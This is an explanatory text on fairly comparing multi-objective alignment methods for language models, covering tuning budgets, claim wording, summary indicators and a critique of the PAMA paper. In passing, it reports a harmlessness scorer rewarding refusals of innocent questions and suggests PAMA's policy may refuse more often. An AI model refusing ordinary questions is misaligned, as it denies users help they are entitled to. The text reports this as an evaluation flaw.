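Tuning also involves choosing an operating point. At 4 billion parameters, chat scores were best with a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷, while scores on fixed tests, such as mathematics and science questions, were best with a rate five times as high. Both settings are on the Pareto front for the two kinds of benchmark. If researchers tune their own method for chat and the baseline for fixed tests, then compare the two on chat, tuning alone gives their method an advantage.

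### Two reproduction notes

Lee and colleagues ran into both problems, poor transfer and questionable tuning data, when they reproduced baselines for MAESTRO. As with Panacea, they had to write their own version of MO-ODPO, which they trained on LLaMA-2-7B. They tried three learning rates, three distributions of preference vectors and two values of β, and selected among them using validation prompts. The front stayed collapsed, with the policies bunched together whatever preference they received. Training for up to four epochs moved the front forward slightly but didn't spread it out.

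Lee and colleagues attribute this to their setting rather than to the method. Gupta and colleagues, who developed MO-ODPO, had reported a well-spread front after training a larger model for longer and updating all its parameters. Lee and colleagues trained only small adapter matrices.

The explanation fits MO-ODPO's training, which depends only on which of two responses has the higher weighted score. If the responses score (3, 3) and (1, 1), the first wins under every preference vector, so the pair cannot teach the policy to respond to preferences. A pair scoring (3, 1) and (1, 3) can, because the winner changes when the first weight passes 0.5. If the starting model rarely produces pairs whose winner depends on the weights, the policy has little to learn from. Lee and colleagues did not test a larger model, so this remains a hypothesis. They were right to leave MO-ODPO out of their main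 results, but as a result their experiments cannot show how MAESTRO compares with MO-ODPO in settings where MO-ODPO works well.

The other note concerns Bone Soups, whose full version includes an extrapolation step with coefficients that need tuning. According to Lee and colleagues, the released code tunes them on validation data that overlaps with the training data. This is less serious than tuning on test prompts because it does not directly inflate the test scores. But a policy may do unusually well on prompts it trained on, so the selected coefficients may be poor choices for new prompts.

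Lee and colleagues left out the extrapolation step to avoid the overlap, but this also removed part of a competing method. The complete version might have narrowed MAESTRO's lead. The test would have been stronger if they had tuned the coefficients on clean validation prompts.

In other respects they treated Bone Soups well. Its main setting is the proportion of the leading reward in each expert's training mixture. They used 0.7 because the front collapsed at 0.6, the value the original paper recommends. They also compared the two methods at three learning rates, and MAESTRO had the better front at each. MAESTRO would therefore also win if each method used its own best of the three rates, because it beats Bone Soups even at the rate that suits Bone Soups best.

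### Setting an equal tuning budget

An equal budget can mean the same number of settings or the same amount of compute, and the choice matters when some methods take more compute to train than others. By Lee and colleagues' figures for one BeaverTails task, 100 GPU hours would be enough for eleven complete MAESTRO runs, five of Rewarded Soups or four of Panacea, but not quite enough for one MORLHF sweep. Comparing methods at equal compute favors those that need less of it, which is fair if users face the same limit. Comparing them at an equal number of settings is the better test of which can produce the best policies when compute is plentiful.

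The new method's tuning budget should include the runs from its development. If researchers tried forty versions before settling on one, they have tuned it forty times, even if the final experiment uses a single setting.

A fair comparison can follow these steps:

1. List the settings to tune for each method, including those that its original paper identifies as important.
2. Give every method the same budget, and state whether it is in settings or GPU hours.
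3. Write down the selection rule before training. For example, choose the setting with the highest hypervolume from a fixed reference point, and apply the same rule to checkpoints.
4. Select settings on validation prompts that overlap with neither the training prompts nor the test prompts.
5. If the best value is at the edge of its range, extend the range for that method.
6. With the selected settings, sweep every preference vector or penalty strength and evaluate all the resulting policies on the test prompts.
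7. Compare the methods at several matched levels of one objective, or of KL divergence, and run any win rates at those points.
8. Report the number of runs and the GPU hours for tuning and for final training, with the spread of results across each grid.

The fifth step uses extra compute, so researchers should set some aside at the start. Mahadik and colleagues found that the best β on their main dataset was always 0.01, the lowest value they tried, and they warn that the true optimum may lie outside the grid.

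Full tuning can take a great deal of compute. Ahrabian and colleagues used roughly 86,000 GPU hours for three methods, and Mahadik and colleagues used 11,849 for DPO alone, including evaluation. Researchers without the compute to retune a baseline can run their new method on the model and data for which the baseline's developers tuned it. These conditions favor the baseline, so a win for the new method is more convincing.

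## Matching the wording of a claim to its evidence

Even after a fair comparison, "our method is better" can mean several things. The table below lists six claims, roughly from narrowest to broadest, and applies each to methods A and B from the running example.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | A compared with B |
|---|---|---|
| "Better at this setting" | One policy from each method, scored on the same prompts, with an interval for the difference | A's (5, 5) beats B's (4, 4) on both objectives |
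| "Better for this preference vector" | Each method's policy for that request, with equal tuning, several seeds and a stated scale for the rewards | For (0.5, 0.5), A scores 5 and B scores 4 |
| "Higher hypervolume from this reference point" | Sweeps of equal size, several seeds, and a reference point fixed in advance | From (0, 0), A has 29 and B has 24 |
| "Preferred by this judge" | A win rate over both orders with its interval, the judge's version and instructions, and response lengths | A judge with equal weights picks A's (5, 5) over B's (8, 1) 62 per cent of the time |
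| "Dominates on these measures" | For every policy of the rival, a policy at least as good on every score, in repeated runs | False, because A covers only (4, 4) |
| "Dominates" | The same result with held-out scorers, human raters and other prompts, against well-tuned baselines | False |

If one method dominates another on the plotted scores, it also has a larger hypervolume for any suitable reference point, and its best weighted score is at least as good for every preference vector. But a judge may still prefer the other method's responses for qualities that the plotted scores don't measure.

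Dropping "on these measures" makes the claim much broader. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the balance their method finds is only as reliable as the reward models behind it, as is true of any method trained on such scores. No experiment can try every scorer and every set of prompts, so an unqualified "dominates" always goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Even the qualified claim will often be false because, as Li and Yao note, two methods' sets are typically incomparable.

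According to the author checklist in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), authors should consider the scope of their claims if they used only a few datasets or runs, and reviewers have instructions not to penalise honesty about limitations. Those instructions address any worry researchers may have that reviewers will mark down a modest claim.

### Why summary numbers cannot settle dominance

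A paper may report hypervolume, mean inner product and spread, each of which assigns a number to one method's set of points without using the other method's set. Zitzler and colleagues proved that no rule for comparing two lists of such numbers, however long the lists, can identify exactly those cases in which one set is better than the other.

The running example shows why. A's three policies average 4.33 on each objective, and so do B's. Suppose a third method, D, has a single policy at (5, 5). A is better than D, because it has the same policy and two others that D does not cover. B is not better than D, because none of its policies scores 5 on both objectives. A rule that uses only the averages gives the same answer for A and B, so it must be wrong about one of them.

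Adding hypervolume to the list would separate A from B, but other pairs of sets would still have identical lists. To prove this, Zitzler and colleagues consider points on a downward-sloping line, where no point dominates another, so any selection of them is a possible front. There are infinitely many selections and infinitely many finite lists of numbers, but the infinity of selections is larger, so the selections cannot all have different lists. Some different fronts must therefore share a list, and a rule based on the list fails for them much as it did for A and B.

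Summary numbers can still prove that one set is better when the two sets' scores don't overlap. If every score in one set is above 5 and every score in the other is below 4, the lowest score of the first and the highest score of the second are enough. Most real fronts overlap too much for this test.

Measures that use both sets at once avoid the problem. One is the coverage indicator, the share of one set's points that the other set covers. A covers one of B's three points and B covers none of A's, so neither set is better than the other. However, comparing five methods this way takes 20 numbers, one for each ordered pair, instead of five.

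The theorem also allows fronts of any size. If every front has at most a fixed number of points, Zitzler and colleagues show that a single number is enough, formed by interleaving the digits of all the coordinates. For example, 0.25 and 0.61 become 0.2651. This number preserves every coordinate, but nobody would report it. Publishing the coordinates gives the same information in a form that people can read.

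In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) adjust the reward weights during training. Their main table for one version of the method lists each front's average accuracy, response length and clarity on mathematics problems. In four of nine settings, this version has better averages than fixed weights on all three objectives. Lu and colleagues warn that better averages do not guarantee Pareto optimality, and they plot the full fronts in an appendix. Their abstract is less carefully worded, describing the method as "consistently achieving Pareto dominant solutions".

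Zitzler and colleagues assume one run of each algorithm, so their results apply to particular sets of points. A claim that one training method is better than another also needs repeated runs.

### How PAMA's developers tested it

He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, describe their method, PAMA, as "consistently outperforming baseline methods". Taken literally, this phrase means that PAMA beats every baseline on every objective in every experiment or, in the terms of the table above, that it dominates on these measures each time.

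PAMA starts from a response's advantage on each objective, which is how much better the response scored than expected. It sets negative advantages to zero, then reinforces the response in proportion to its smallest advantage. A response with advantages of 3 and 1 counts as 1, while one with advantages of 3 and −1 counts as 0. PAMA therefore learns mainly from responses that do better than expected on every objective.

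He and Maghsudi ran three main experiments:

| Model | Objectives | Training seeds | Results reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 125 million parameters | Positive film reviews, length | 8 | Curves and test averages |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion parameters | Humour, length | 1 | Curves only |
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion parameters | Harmlessness, length | 1 | Curves and test averages |

Every experiment rewards longer responses. The length reward is the response's length divided by 140, with upper and lower limits. This is a reasonable test of an optimiser because length is measured exactly, so a policy cannot gain by exploiting a scorer's errors. But length is a poor measure of quality, since repetition raises the reward as much as useful detail does. He and Maghsudi give informativeness and conciseness as an example of conflicting objectives, yet none of the experiments rewards conciseness.

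The other scores come from the same classifiers and reward models that guided training. The harmlessness scorer is built on GPT-2 and appears to be the one that gave high scores to refusals of innocent questions in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

He and Maghsudi compare PAMA with two baselines: MORLHF, whose weights they do not give, and MGDA-UB, an approximate version of an algorithm that searches for updates that improve all objectives. Their implementation of MGDA-UB chooses its weights from the advantages, much as PAMA does, but keeps the negative ones, so the comparison with MGDA-UB mostly tests the effect of discarding negative advantages. Discarding them in MORLHF too would show whether PAMA's way of combining objectives adds anything.

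Without sweeps, each method has only one operating point per experiment, so the results contain no fronts to compare. MORLHF's missing weights matter especially for LLaMA-2, where the length reward can reach about 29. With equal weights, an extra 140 units of length would count as much as one point of harmlessness. Putting more weight on harmlessness might have produced a much safer MORLHF policy.

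**Seeds.** Eight seeds support the film-review curves, which include standard deviations. The curves for the other two models each come from a single seed.

PAMA also has a proof by He and Maghsudi that, under some assumptions, training converges to a Pareto stationary point, from which no small change improves every objective at once. This does not establish that PAMA beats the baselines, because a very different policy could still dominate the one it reaches.

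### Which claims the PAMA results support

These are the average rewards on the test prompts:

| Model | Objective | MGDA-UB | MORLHF | PAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Sentiment | 1.47 | 1.62 | 2.32 |
| GPT-2 | Length | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.42 |
| LLaMA-2 | Harmlessness | −0.28 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| LLaMA-2 | Length | 9.08 | 5.35 | 3.14 |

On film reviews, PAMA's policy dominates both baseline policies. With LLaMA-2, PAMA has the highest harmlessness score but the lowest length score, so no method dominates another. According to the caption for these results, however, PAMA effectively optimises both objectives.

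Researchers have to choose the direction of each objective before they see the results, because that choice can change where a method dominates. If shorter responses count as better, PAMA dominates on LLaMA-2, where its responses are both shorter and more harmless, but it no longer dominates on GPT-2, where its film reviews are longer.

He and Maghsudi also describe PAMA as achieving a favourable trade-off on LLaMA-2, but whether it is favourable depends on the user's preferences. On the raw scores, PAMA has the highest weighted score only if harmlessness gets more than about 89 per cent of the weight. With equal weights it comes last, at 1.8 against 2.6 for MORLHF and 4.4 for MGDA-UB. Equal weights on these scales strongly favour length, however, so this ranking does not mean the baselines are better.

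Hypervolume would not settle the question either. With the reference point at a harmlessness of −0.3 and a length of 0, PAMA has the largest hypervolume and MGDA-UB the smallest. Lowering the harmlessness coordinate to −1 reverses the order of all three methods:

| Reference point | MGDA-UB | MORLHF | PAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.3, 0) | 0.14 | 0.90 | 2.33 |
| (−1, 0) | 6.50 | 4.65 | 4.52 |

Another possible explanation for the LLaMA-2 scores is that PAMA's policy refuses more often than the others. Its responses would then tend to be short, and this harmlessness scorer may reward the refusals. The averages don't show whether this happened, but reading a few dozen responses probably would.

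| Possible claim about PAMA | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|
| With GPT-2, its policy scores higher than both baseline policies on sentiment and length | Yes, at the settings tested |
| With LLaMA-2, its policy has the highest harmlessness score | Yes, for one training run |
| It outperforms the baselines in every experiment | No, because it has the lowest length score with LLaMA-2 |
| It gives the best balance with LLaMA-2 | Only for some preferences, so the claim needs a stated preference vector and reward scale |
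| It reaches trade-offs that MORLHF cannot | Unknown without a sweep of MORLHF's weights |
| Its responses are funnier or safer | Unknown without held-out scorers or human ratings |

A more accurate summary would be that PAMA scored highest on both objectives with GPT-2, but with LLaMA-2 it scored highest on harmlessness and lowest on length.

He and Maghsudi deserve credit for how much they disclose. They give the length formulas, the scorers and most of the training settings, and state which curves come from training data and which from test prompts. They explain that they used single seeds for the larger models because of the computation required. Most importantly, they report the LLaMA-2 averages that contradict their broadest claim. Readers cannot check the humour experiment in the same way because the paper gives its results only as curves.

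PAMA did poorly in a later test, though the result is hard to interpret. Lu and colleagues could not find public code, so they wrote their own version from the paper and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. With three reinforcement-learning algorithms, PAMA's average accuracy was 0.34 to 0.38, compared with 0.78 to 0.84 for the fixed-weight baselines. PAMA's responses were also more than twice as long, although this time shorter responses were better.

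This is weak evidence about PAMA in its original setting. Lu and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, using three objectives instead of two and settings from a paper about different tasks and a different algorithm. PAMA may have had too few useful examples, since it reinforces only responses that do better than expected on every objective. If advantages were independent and positive half the time, a quarter of responses would qualify with two objectives and an eighth with three. The starting model's scores would help show whether PAMA had learned anything, and public code would have removed the doubt about the implementation.

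### What to publish

Each of these materials lets readers check a different part of a comparison:

| Material | What a reader can recompute |
|---|---|
| Objective vectors for every run, including dominated points and the starting model | Dominance, hypervolume from any reference point, weighted scores, and variation between seeds |
| Responses, with their prompts | Scores from a new reward model or judge, refusal rates, and lengths |
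| Judge's version, prompts and every verdict, in both orders | Win rates under any rule for ties, position bias, and intervals |
| Length of every response | Length-controlled win rates, when combined with the verdicts |
| Reference point | The published hypervolumes |
| Selection rule, with the scores of every setting tried | Whether the chosen setting follows the rule, and how typical settings perform |

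If a paper reports scores for individual prompts as well as the objective vectors, readers can run a paired bootstrap, which is impossible from averages alone.

When time or space is short, researchers should prioritize reporting the objective vectors, then the reference point and the selection rule. These fit in a page or two of an appendix and require no new experiments.

Responses should come next, because readers can measure their lengths and collect new scores and verdicts on them. Eleven preference vectors, five seeds and 500 prompts produce 27,500 responses per method, or roughly 33 megabytes of text at 200 words each. At the price Han and Kim paid, judging 500 pairs of these responses in both orders would cost about 2.50 dollars.

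If even that is too much, researchers can publish the responses from the operating points named in their main claims and a random sample of the rest. If some responses to harmful prompts are too dangerous to release, researchers can instead publish the scores, lengths and verdicts for those prompts, and mark which responses were refusals.

The original verdicts are worth keeping even when the responses are public, because a provider may withdraw or change the judge, and then nobody can reproduce the published win rate from the responses alone.
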